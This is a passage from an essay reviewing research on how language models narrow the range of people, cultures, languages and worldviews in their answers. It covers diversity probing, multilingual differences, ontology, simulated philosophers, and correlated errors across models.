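The percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the prompts asked for well-known people and most of the 4,983 composers on Wikipedia's list are not well known. There is also no human comparison, and people asked for a physicist would presumably often name Einstein. Still, obscurity cannot explain why no model ever named the film composers John Williams or Hans Zimmer.

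People often ask chatbots questions that have more than one valid answer. Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 500 short questions from chatbot users, and it labeled 75 percent as having more than one valid answer.

### Accessible and latent diversity

A model that always names Hawking may be unable to name any other physicist, or it may be able to name hundreds but rarely do so. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by measuring diversity in two ways. Accessible diversity is the range that ordinary prompting brings out, measured by repeating the same prompt 100 times. Latent diversity is the larger range that persistent probing can recover. To measure it, they start 100 new conversations one after another, each time listing everyone named so far and instructing the model to avoid them. The accessible–latent ratio is accessible diversity divided by latent diversity.

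With the list of exclusions, Gemini 3 wrote articles about 92 different valid physicists, while a hundred ordinary requests had produced about three (a ratio of 0.03). Across all prompts, the probing recovered an average of 88 names from Gemini 3 but only 31 from the small model Qwen 3, which often repeated itself or named people who did not qualify. Gemini 3's narrowness therefore comes mostly from what it brings up by default, while Qwen 3 seems to have less knowledge to draw on.

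The ratio can mislead when read alone, because a model with little latent diversity can get a high ratio from the small denominator. For stories about a well-known poet, GPT-4o's ratio was 21, because ordinary prompting produced 21 valid names and the probing produced one. Latent diversity should never be smaller than accessible diversity, so in such cases the probing failed to measure it correctly. Among other failures, the probing produced invented characters and answers about no identifiable person.

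Ordinary users ask follow-up questions rather than keep lists of exclusions. Ten separate requests produced 2.9 different valid names on average. When the user kept asking for a different person over ten turns of one conversation, the model produced 8.2, about as many as in ten rounds of probing.

The models also differed more from one another with follow-up questions than under probing. Over ten answers per prompt, the ten models together named 511 different people in the conversations but only 275 under probing. When Einstein and Newton are excluded, different models seem to move on to the same next most famous names.

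### How the range can grow and still be narrow

Wright and colleagues found that diversity is growing, while Kirsten and colleagues found models that keep naming the same few people. The findings differ partly because a model's range can grow and still be narrow. If a model goes from naming 2 percent of the people on a list to naming 4 percent, its range has doubled, but it still omits 96 percent of them.

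Wright and colleagues name a topic in the prompt, such as Claude Shannon, and count what the models write about it, while Kirsten and colleagues let the model choose the person. A newer model can give a fuller and more varied account of Shannon and still pick Alan Turing whenever someone asks for a famous computer scientist.

Some of Kirsten and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested an older and a newer model from each of five developers, and in four cases the newer one named fewer people in ten ordinary answers. The average fell from 3.5 to 1.9 between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and from 3.5 to 2.0 between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 was small enough to be due to chance, and Mistral's newer model named slightly more people than its older one. The paired models differ in size, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, newer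 models have more to say about a given subject but choose their subjects more predictably.

The results also depend on the measure. When Wright and colleagues rescored the same responses with average cosine similarity, the main measure in *Artificial Hivemind*, most of the growth disappeared, along with the effects of retrieval and model size. Studies that rely on embeddings could therefore easily miss a real increase in detail.

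### What never reached the training text

Web searches and Wikipedia lists contain only what somebody has written down and put online, so even perfect coverage of them would leave out a great deal. Aeon's *Holes in the web*, also titled *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, gives figures for Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. English is spoken by about 20 percent of the world's people and makes up 44 percent of the archive, while Hindi is spoken by 7.5 percent and makes up 0.2 percent. English therefore has roughly 80 times as much text per speaker as Hindi. Tamil, with more than 86 million speakers, makes up 0.04 percent.

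Translation can't fully fill these gaps because much local knowledge exists in only one language. Aeon cites research that recorded 12,495 uses of medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75 percent of these uses were known to speakers of only one local language.

Other knowledge has hardly been written down in any language. In Bengaluru, in southern India, a community called the Neeruganti managed a system of connected lakes for centuries. They shared out the water, cleared the channels and advised farmers on what to plant given the year's rain. Dams and boreholes later displaced them. People now trying to restore the lakes ask Neeruganti elders for advice, because the elders pass on their knowledge by word of mouth in their own language. A builder who revives traditional techniques told Aeon that the last artisan who knew how to make a kind of limestone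 brick had died before the builder could learn the method. Skills like this are partly physical, so even a written description might not preserve them.

The knowledge that models leave out is not always correct, however. The Aeon essay opens with a father whose tumour disappeared while he was taking a traditional herbal oil instead of having surgery, and its author still finds it hard to believe that the oil worked. A model that recommended the oil would cover more traditions but might lead to deaths. Deciding whether a gap matters therefore requires some standard of validity, and communities disagree about those standards too.

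### Whose account of a subject?

To see whether models draw more on English or local-language sources, Wright and colleagues took the topics from eight countries with large Wikipedias in a local language. They compared the claims that models had made from memory with the English and local-language articles on each topic, then computed the effective number of matching claims for each article.

For five of the eight countries, the models' answers reflected significantly more of the English article than of the local one. The other three showed no significant difference. The prompts and answers were all in English, so the result applies to English-speaking users asking about, say, a Brazilian president. Some of the difference may also come from how long the articles are in each encyclopedia, since a longer article contains more claims that an answer could match.

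An earlier study, *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, trust and politics, with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 nations with suitable data, the resemblance fell as cultural distance from the United States grew (correlation −0.70). It was even more strongly correlated with national income and human development (0.85), so the pattern may have as much to do with wealth as with American culture.

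Those questions are mostly about values, but another test comes closer to ways of knowing. People see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that belong together. They can pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, or shampoo with hair because people wash hair with shampoo. People in Western, industrialized societies choose by category more often than people elsewhere. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

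Atari and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from such societies, but they did not test the cause. The model they used is also several generations old.

### Does asking in another language help?

If a model has learned different things from Hindi text than from English text, a question in Hindi might bring out what it learned from the Hindi text. Goethals and Rhue (2024), in *One world, one opinion?*, sent 11,250 prompts to three models in ten languages, each asking for the greatest or most famous person in one of 15 fields. They found what they call a superstar effect, with one person appearing in more than two thirds of the answers in every field. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4 percent of the answers about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96.3 percent of those about economists. Shakespeare was the writer named most often in each of the ten languages, including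 Bengali and Arabic.

An answer contained 5.8 names on average, so Turing often appeared alongside others. The effect was also weaker outside the sciences, with the models naming 384 different poets but only 97 physicists. For political figures, Gandhi came first in most languages, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Goethals and Rhue did not ask people the same questions. They also warn that their name-finding software works less well for Arabic names than for Western ones, which may have hidden some local figures.

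The language of a question is least likely to affect whether models name superstars. Disputed inventions are a better test of its effect, because different countries credit different people. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 recent models questions such as "Who invented the radio?" in 12 languages. The questions covered 21 disputes and produced 75,896 usable answers. Most answers acknowledged that the credit is disputed, and only 4.6 percent gave one name as settled fact. But the language of the question affected which names came up.

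| Claimant | Named when asked in the claimant's national language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (airplane) | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers (airplane) | 99% | 98% |
| Isaac Newton (calculus) | 100% | 100% |

The most famous claimants appear in every language, and the others appear most reliably in their own languages. This fits the superstar effect but also shows its limits. A Brazilian who asks in Portuguese will probably read about both Santos-Dumont and the Wright brothers, while someone who asks in English is more likely to miss Santos-Dumont. Variation between languages is similar to latent diversity because the model can produce the other account, but only people who ask in the right language see it by default.

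Longer answers don't explain the difference, since answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter. The length of the claimant's Wikipedia article in that language doesn't explain it either, although Guey and colleagues point out that one article is a poor stand-in for everything written in a language. Almost all the answers were in the language of the question, so the study can't separate the effect of asking in Russian from that of answering in Russian.

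*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that models answered factual questions about a country best in Western languages, even when the country had a language of its own. This may not mean that models know more facts in English, since a model can fail a question in Telugu either because it lacks the fact or because it reads Telugu badly.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated the two explanations with about 80 models and 13 languages. They compared each model's performance in English and in the local language twice, first on general questions and then on questions about local culture. The general questions show how much the model loses through weaker command of the language. Subtracting that loss from the difference on the cultural questions leaves the part due to knowledge:

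knowledge gap = (local − English, on cultural questions) − (local − English, on general questions)

The scores are log-odds adjusted for question difficulty. On general questions, models scored 1.22 lower in Telugu and Nepali than in English, so their odds of a correct answer were about 3.4 times better in English. On questions about local culture, they scored only 0.27 lower. The knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95 in favour of the local languages. It favoured the local language in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language.

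Most users of the weaker models don't see this advantage, because the models' poor command of the language outweighs it. The four strongest commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most of the cultural questions better in the local language without any correction. The method assumes that a question is equally hard in both languages. Native speakers checked the translations, but a question about a local festival may still lose a helpful clue when the festival's name is translated into English, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the resulting difference to knowledge. The questions were also multiple choice, so the result shows what models can recognize, not what they would bring up in an open answer.

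*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a similar result for mythology. The 18 open models it examined encode mythological knowledge that their answers omit. Whether a model answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.57 between two wordings in the same language. The correlation was only 0.29 between English and the culture's own language, so each language brought out a partly different set of facts.

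Models' answers still depend on the language of the question when the models are given documents. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) gave models two Wikipedia texts, in different languages, that contradicted each other on a fact. The answers mostly followed the text in the language of the question, so asking the same question in the other language often produced a different answer from the same evidence.

Results for advice, opinions and customs are less consistent. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that general requests for advice got culturally different answers in six languages, including Hindi and Swahili. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found few significant differences between the values that models expressed in English and in Chinese. Results also depend heavily on the model. On questions from Swiss popular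 votes, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages 97.9 percent of the time, while a Mistral model did so only 50 percent of the time. The Mistral model supported 17 percent of the proposals in German and 82 percent in Romansh. It often refused to answer in Romansh, and the difference looks more like unreliability than a Romansh point of view.

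Survey data can show whether such variation is accurate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how appropriate people in different societies find everyday behaviours. The predictions varied less between societies than people's actual answers did. Asking in the local language reduced this shortfall by 22 to 69 percent, depending on the model, but every model still made the societies look too similar.

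Language also identifies a country only roughly. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that changing the prompt language moved a model's opinions toward a country's more effectively when only that country used the language. A model asked a question in Spanish may give something like the average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world, which a Bolivian and a Spaniard might both find foreign.

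## Do models take one picture of reality for granted?

Two chatbots can draw on sources from different countries and credit different inventors, yet still make the same assumptions about what exists. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of narrowness is a problem in its own right. They want AI bias researchers, who mostly study values, to also examine what a system treats as real or possible.

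In their therapy example, someone who checks a chatbot for biased values might find that it ignores or censors certain identities. If they also checked its ontology, they might notice that it treats healing as something that happens inside one person, and so never suggests healing as a community or through a spiritual tradition. Correcting the biased values would not correct this assumption. Even if a developer tuned the model to favour the interests of the group, it could still treat a group as a number of separate individuals.

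Haghighi and colleagues call the resulting damage ontological harm. They define it as the negative, often long-term effects of systems and practices that "constrain or foreclose ways of being in the world" and so limit what people consider possible, or can talk and think about. Because the definition concerns effects on people, a narrow answer could cause ontological harm but does not by itself show that any has occurred.

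The idea has older sources. In 1986 the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the philosopher Fernando Flores wrote that "in designing tools we are designing ways of being". A calendar program divided into slots encourages its users to think of time as something to fill. The anthropologist Annemarie Mol argues that reality itself is multiple and that people's practices help shape it. Arturo Escobar, another anthropologist, writes of a "pluriverse", a world in which many worlds fit, and wants designers to make room for more than one. People can take the worry about chatbots seriously without accepting that there are many realities, but how serious the worry is depends partly on whether many realities exist.

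### Trees and humans

Haghighi and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree in four ways: plainly, after the sentence "I'm from Iran", in Persian, and after the sentence "everything in the world is connected". According to the paper, all four pictures showed symmetrical branches on an isolated trunk, with no visible roots and no connection to other living things. The pictures left out much of what a tree is to someone who thinks of it as part of a network of roots and fungi that exchange water and carbon.

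*When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), an account of the study by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, contradicts the paper's description of the fourth picture. In this version, the prompt about connection did produce roots, after the mention of Iran had produced only a desert and stereotypical Iranian patterns. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether a broad hint was enough to change what the model drew.

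Either way, four pictures are weak evidence about ontology. Most photographs and drawings of trees presumably leave out the roots, since roots are underground. Even a botanist who studies fungal networks might leave them out if asked to draw a tree.

For the second exercise, which used words, the researchers developed fourteen questions in conversation with GPT-3.5, then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Bard each question once. Some questions, such as "What is an ontology?", asked about ontology directly. Others, such as "What is a human?", tested the chatbots' implicit assumptions.

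All four chatbots described a human as a biological individual. Bard added that no single answer is accepted in all cultures and disciplines, and both Bard and GPT-4 offered several definitions, including a biological and a cultural one. But each definition started from a single separate organism. Some biologists instead regard a human as a symbiotic being that includes its gut microbes, and some traditions understand a person through relationships with others. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers explicitly asked it to consider non-Western ontologies.

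Another question was what view of reality a person might form after memorizing all of a chatbot's training text. Copilot, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested Western positions such as dualism and idealism, and Bard's suggestions included empiricism. None mentioned a non-Western philosophy until prompted for one in the next question. GPT-3.5 then named Taoism but listed "African ontologies" as a single entry, and GPT-4 gave Buddhism its own entry but grouped all Indigenous ontologies together. The chatbots usually listed Western schools of thought individually. Bard was more specific about non-Western thought than the others, and mentioned whakapapa, a Māori concept of genealogy.

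These alternatives resemble the latent diversity that Kirsten and colleagues measured, because the models could produce them but did not by default. But Haghighi and colleagues doubt that asking for them is enough, because the models often responded with stereotypes. They conclude that collecting more varied training text would not by itself solve the problem, since models already fail to produce much of the variety they have.

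Stanford HAI describes the exercise as a systematic analysis, but the researchers say they did not attempt an exhaustive audit and wanted to show what kinds of assumption one can find. With one answer per question, chance could account for some of the differences between chatbots. The researchers also interpreted the answers through their own concepts and had no answers from people for comparison. Most people asked what a human is would probably start with a biological individual too. Nobody seems to have repeated either exercise on the models of 2025 and 2026.

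### Four orientations

Haghighi and colleagues offer four "orientations", which are questions that a designer can ask about any system.

| Orientation | Question | Example from the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Does the system make room for several ways of grasping reality? | Every definition of a human began with a biological individual. |
| Groundedness | Does it connect a way of understanding to particular people and places? | Some answers referred only to "African ontologies". Others named Asase Yaa, Mother Earth in Akan cosmology. |
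| Liveliness | Does it treat ways of understanding as changing? | Bard called its own view of the world fluid, but did not present its other answers as provisional. |
| Enactment | Does it act on what it professes? | Chatbots wrote that definitions of a human vary, then relied on a single one in the rest of their answers. |

Enactment is probably the most useful of the four for testing newer models. A developer can easily train a chatbot to add that other cultures see things differently, but it is harder to get it to reason from one of those views when someone asks for advice about a sick parent or a dry field.

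The researchers also applied the four questions to Generative Agents, a 2023 program in which a language model controls 25 characters in a simulated world. Each character starts with a paragraph about its job, personality and relationships. The program records what happens to the character and selects memories for the model's prompt by relevance, recency and importance. The language model rates the importance of each event, giving eating breakfast a low score and a breakup a high one. When the scores add up to a set limit, which happens two or three times a day, the model condenses recent memories into general insights, a step called reflection.

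This design leaves out much of human life. It assigns importance scores only to events during waking hours, so a dream or a vision can never become an important memory, although many cultures value such experiences highly. If a user sets a character's stove on fire, the character will react, but the fire cannot change the paragraph that defines who the character is. The program also treats memory as belonging only to individuals, which excludes memories that belong to a family or a place.

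In the program's evaluation, judges rated the characters' behaviour as more believable when the full program produced it than when human workers played the same characters. Haghighi and colleagues suspect that the test rewarded perfect recall and penalised ordinary human mistakes, or that the workers did badly because they had to act within the program's constraints.

This analysis depends less on chance than the chatbot exercise, because the developers published their code and anyone can check what it stores. However, a simplification in a simulation is not necessarily a claim about people, since the developers could leave dreams out and still agree that they matter. The worry is more convincing in the long run, if other programmers copy the design until it becomes the standard way to represent a person.

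### The categories in ordinary answers

A chatbot asked about its own ontology may only repeat what is in philosophy books. In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 which general categories it used. It listed categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily the ones that appeared in its other answers.

They therefore asked indirect questions, such as "What is the difference between a monkey and a hammer?" ChatGPT answered that a monkey is a living organism and a hammer is an inanimate object, although nobody had mentioned those categories. They then used the categories in follow-up questions, such as whether shadows are inanimate objects.

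Köhler and Neuhaus do not believe a language model has an ontology in the strict sense. It contains no document listing its categories, and in their view it has no understanding that could amount to a conception of the world. They instead define ontology for texts. A text is committed to a category if it logically entails that members of the category exist, so "The dog chased a shadow" is committed to dogs and shadows. An ontology of the text is a set of sentences about how its categories are related, which should contradict the text as little as possible.

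Applying this method to ChatGPT's answers produced a fairly traditional hierarchy. In it, everything is an entity, and most entities are either concrete or abstract. Concrete entities are objects or occurrences, objects are natural or artificial, and natural objects are living or non-living. The answers also treated a person as distinct from that person's life, and a duck sitting on a table as two objects that do not make up a third. A river would presumably be classed with stones as a non-living natural object, and under that classification it makes little sense to ask what people owe the river.

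ChatGPT's hierarchy is not the only reasonable one. Köhler and Neuhaus cite a survey that compares 37 general hierarchies of this kind, and they found that ChatGPT's differs too much from a widely used one, Basic Formal Ontology, for any simple conversion between the two.

ChatGPT was also inconsistent. It classified a shadow as a concrete entity in one conversation and denied this in another. It described national flags as both physical and abstract, then said a flag is physical and not abstract. Köhler and Neuhaus call this tendency to put one thing into incompatible categories "ontological overload". They trace it to how language models learn words. A person building an ontology distinguishes the coin as a piece of metal from the value it represents, while a model learns to use "coin" suitably in each context without making this distinction.

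ChatGPT therefore did not take one complete picture of reality for granted. But its contradictions are not pluralism, because someone who hears one day that a shadow is a concrete entity and the next day that it isn't has not learned a second way of understanding shadows. The stable distinctions, such as the one between living and non-living things, matter more for the worry about narrow ontology because they underlie a great many answers. They may be less stable than they look, since Köhler and Neuhaus included only categories that ChatGPT used consistently across contexts.

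### Worldviews of newer models

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) provides the closest evidence about current systems. It gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models from six developers, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered each questionnaire ten times, with every question in a new conversation.

The first questionnaire has eighteen statements about what the world is like, and 5,171 adults had already answered it. One of its four scales, called Alive, measures whether someone sees the world as animate and intentional or as mechanical and indifferent. This is fairly close to the difference between seeing a river as able to withhold its water and seeing it only as a water supply. People averaged 3.01 on Alive, which runs from 0 to 5. The models as a group scored below people on all four scales, and the gap was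 largest for Alive. They also differed less from one another than people do.

The second questionnaire has 42 multiple-choice questions with 119 possible positions, on topics such as the source of morality and whether nature is conscious. The eight models were unanimous on 53 of the positions, meaning that either all of them chose the position every time or none ever did. This count somewhat overstates the agreement, because a question with four options adds four unanimous positions if every model always picks the same one.

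In a comparison of whole answers, two runs of the same model differed on 13 percent of the questions on average, and runs of two different models differed on 22 percent. Part of the difference between models would therefore appear even if someone ran the same model twice. No human results exist for this questionnaire, so it is unknown how much more people would disagree.

The models did disagree on some of the questions that matter most to critics like Haghighi, including whether morality has a transcendent source, whether tradition is a source of knowledge, and whether mechanisms explain the world. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese developers, endorsed collectivism.

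The answers also changed with the prompt. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues added "You are a philosopher", the models moved toward the view that reality is spiritual. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care raised their scores on Alive and made them more likely to call nature conscious. Long conversations between two copies of a model had similar effects. The models can evidently write from other pictures of reality, so the narrowness is mostly in their default answers. One older model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored closer to people before post-training than after, which suggests that post-training contributes to those defaults.

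The comparison with people is biased because the human sample was self-selected, English-speaking and mostly American. Multiple-choice questions show only which of the listed positions a model picks, so they cannot reveal an assumption that all the options share.

### Simulated philosophers

A model with a narrow default might still represent other views well when someone asks for them. The views of professional philosophers are a good test of this, because philosophers disagree about what exists. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 of them stated their positions on 100 questions.

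Models will take sides on such questions when told to. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal experiment, required five models to say how they would answer if they had opinions. One set of answers included the B-theory of time, according to which no moment is specially "now". But a model's stated position may have little connection to its other answers. Köhler and Neuhaus found that ChatGPT was inconsistent about whether people who have died still exist in any sense, a question close to the one the B-theory is meant to settle.

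Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, asked seven models to imitate particular philosophers. They collected the public profiles and survey answers of 277 philosophers. In each prompt, they gave a model one philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and asked how that philosopher would answer a survey question. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on earlier survey answers.

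They converted the answers to a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured the variance on each question. It averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the simulated ones, so the human variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high.

Seventeen of the questions belong to metaphysics and cover time, free will, causation, abstract objects, personal identity and whether a statue is the same thing as the lump of clay it is made of. Llama 3.1 8B gave every simulated philosopher the same answer about the statue. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were largest in the philosophy of religion and moderate in metaphysics, which ranked seventh of fourteen fields. Shi and Haupt report variance only for the survey as a whole, so it is unclear how much variance was lost in metaphysics.

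Some of the loss probably comes from how they ran the models. They set the temperature to 0, so a model always gave its most probable answer. The variance of a group's answers has two parts:

total variance = average variance within profiles + variance between the profiles' averages

Imagine 100 philosophers with identical profiles, of whom 60 accept a view and 40 reject it. The variance of their answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that had learned this split exactly would still answer "accept" a hundred times at temperature 0, and its variance would be 0. Temperature 0 therefore removes the first part of the sum, however accurate the model is. The real philosophers answered only about 19 questions each, perhaps the ones on which they had firm views, which could have increased the variance of their answers. The study is good evidence against replacing a panel of experts with a model run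 in this way, but weaker evidence that models lack information about how much philosophers disagree. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of temperature to future work.

The models also relied on stereotypes. In GPT-5.1's answers, specializing in the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with the biological view of personal identity, which holds that a person continues to exist as long as the organism does. The full survey found no significant link between the two, and its strongest correlation between any professional characteristic and any view was 0.29. The 0.93 correlation may be partly due to the temperature setting of 0, which can exaggerate a small real difference between groups. But Shi and Haupt also offer a plausible explanation, which is that "biology" in the profile resembles "biological" in the answer. The Iranian tree may have appeared for a similar reason, because a label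 in the prompt brought out whatever is most often associated with it in the training text.

Even a perfect simulation of the 277 philosophers would have covered only part of the range of views that concerns Escobar. They were professionals with online profiles, and about 74 percent were North American. They disagree about whether a statue is identical to its clay, but the survey had no question about whether people can owe something to a river.

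### Many realities, or many views of one?

If a chatbot mentioned that some people in a valley regard their river as a being, it could still mean that there is one river about which people hold different beliefs. Mol goes further, aiming to "multiply reality" and not just the "eyes of the beholder", in phrases quoted by Haghighi and colleagues. On this view, the river that engineers measure and the river that receives offerings are different realities, and people's practices help to bring about each one.

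The philosopher Donald Davidson attacked a related idea in his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". His target was the claim that people can organize experience in ways so different that nobody could translate between them. Familiar versions include the claim that the Hopi language structures time differently from European languages, and Thomas Kuhn's remark that scientists before and after a revolution work in different worlds. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, lays out Davidson's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

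1. A conceptual scheme belongs to a language, or to a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two schemes are rivals only if translation between them fails.
2. If translation failed completely, we would have no reason to think that the other side was using a language at all.
3. If it failed in part, we would still have to interpret the rest. We can't work out what speakers mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean. The only way to begin is to assume that they agree with us about most things.
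4. Any disagreement we discover therefore stands out against a large shared background, and nothing we could discover would show that someone lives in a different world.

People who seem to live in different worlds may, as Davidson puts it, be "only words apart".

Denson applies this to language models. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi has argued that a model, which has no senses, builds a self-contained world out of relations between words. Denson answers that readers can recognize a model's mistakes only because most of its sentences concern the same things people talk about. If Denson is right, a chatbot talks about the same world as its users and has no separate reality to impose on them. It is narrow in which parts of that world it mentions and how it describes them.

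Pluralists can reply that Davidson attacks the idea of a scheme that organizes neutral content, and that Mol does not describe reality in that way. They also do not have to claim that other realities are impossible to translate. Haghighi and colleagues cite Robin Kimmerer, an ecologist and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, who writes in English about trees both as organisms that exchange minerals and as givers of gifts. Kimmerer's readers can follow both descriptions, but reading may not give them a life in which people receive gifts from trees and give something back.

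A defender of one reality can accept all of this and ask what the extra realities add. On this view, some people measure the river and others make offerings to it, all in the same valley. A pluralist can answer that this description already presupposes one side's view, because it treats the measured river as real and the offerings as mere human behaviour. Davidson's argument shows that we could not recognize a completely foreign scheme, but it does not settle this disagreement, including whether people can owe a river anything.

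Talk of many ontologies also has critics who share the pluralists' concern for Indigenous thought. Haghighi and colleagues, citing the anthropologists David Graeber and Zoe Todd, acknowledge that such talk can make other people's ordinary lives seem exotic and separate from "reality". A chatbot could have the same effect if it added a paragraph on Indigenous ontologies to every answer about rivers.

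If there is only one world, much of the worry about models sharing one picture of it still holds. People can accept all the same facts about how carbon moves between roots and fungi and still disagree about whether the fungi are part of the tree. The best boundary may depend on whether someone is felling timber or restoring a forest. If a model always uses the same boundary, its users are less likely to think of the others, even though its answers contain nothing false. But the model could not make other pictures of reality unintelligible to them, because anyone can explain the alternatives in ordinary language, and a better prompt can often bring them out. Some alternatives may also be false. If a river cannot intend anything, an answer that doesn't mention its intentions leaves out what some people believe about the river, but nothing about how it behaves.

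If there are many realities, the potential loss is larger, and chatbots are less able to repair it. Haghighi and colleagues cite the scholar Vanessa Watts, who argues that colonialism turned Indigenous origin stories, which people once lived out in treaties and agreements, into myths. By that standard, a fuller description of the river as a being would still be only a description. The relationship's survival would depend mainly on what the people of the valley keep doing at the river. A chatbot could harm it by drawing them away from those practices, even if all its answers were accurate.

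## Why do models from different developers agree?

Models from different companies name the same trees, compare time to a river and start from the same definition of a human. The usual explanation is that they learned from the same text. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check how much of it two models share. Other explanations also fit many of the observations. Developers use similar designs and tuning methods, and some train on text that other models generated. Models might also agree because they are all getting better at describing the same world.

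If shared text causes the agreement, a developer who collected different text would get a model that agrees less with the others. If models are instead converging on the truth, different text would matter little, and much of the agreement would be welcome.

### What shared errors cost

Researchers call it a monoculture when many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. Suppose three advisers each get one question in five wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of questions, and a majority vote is wrong on 10.4 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, all three are wrong on 20 percent, and a second or third opinion adds no information. Measuring each adviser's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference, because it is 80 percent in both cases.

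*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a model of hiring to show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm is better than the evaluators it replaces. Two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The first firm hires its top-ranked candidate, and the second hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

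A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. One ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan use divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Suppose that number is 2 for the firms' own evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. The algorithm is then slightly more accurate, putting the best candidate first 60 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for an evaluator.

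| Average value of the person hired | First firm | Second firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own evaluators | 1.429 | 1.054 | 2.483 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 1.478 | 1.000 | 2.478 |

The first firm gains from the better ranking. The second firm loses because the first has already taken the top choice from their shared list. With its own evaluator, the second firm would get its first choice whenever the two lists had different top choices. Together the firms end up slightly worse off, but neither has a reason to go back, because a firm that did so alone would average 1.23 instead of 1.24.

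The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also modest. One is about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different assumption about ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its hiring model, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere.

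### The same wrong answers

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
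|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

Kim and colleagues checked which features predict agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same architecture did so 7.6 points more often. But a typical pair with neither in common still agreed about 40 percent of the time, so sharing a company and architecture explains only a small part of the agreement above chance. On HELM, agreement on errors was also 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

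This analysis has no variable for training data, so it can't show that training data is the cause. Two models from one company usually share design and tuning as well as data. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. Other pairs presumably learned from the web too but agree far less, which suggests that something more specific than the public web can make models agree.

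If better models converge on the truth, they should share right answers, but the result about accuracy is that they share wrong ones. The two could still be compatible. The questions that strong models still miss may be ones where a particular wrong option is nearly right, a possibility Kim and colleagues raise. Answer keys can also contain mistakes, and two models that both give the correct answer to such a question would be counted as sharing an error.

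### How much agreement to expect

The chance figures above assume that when a model answers wrongly, it is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much depends on such assumptions.

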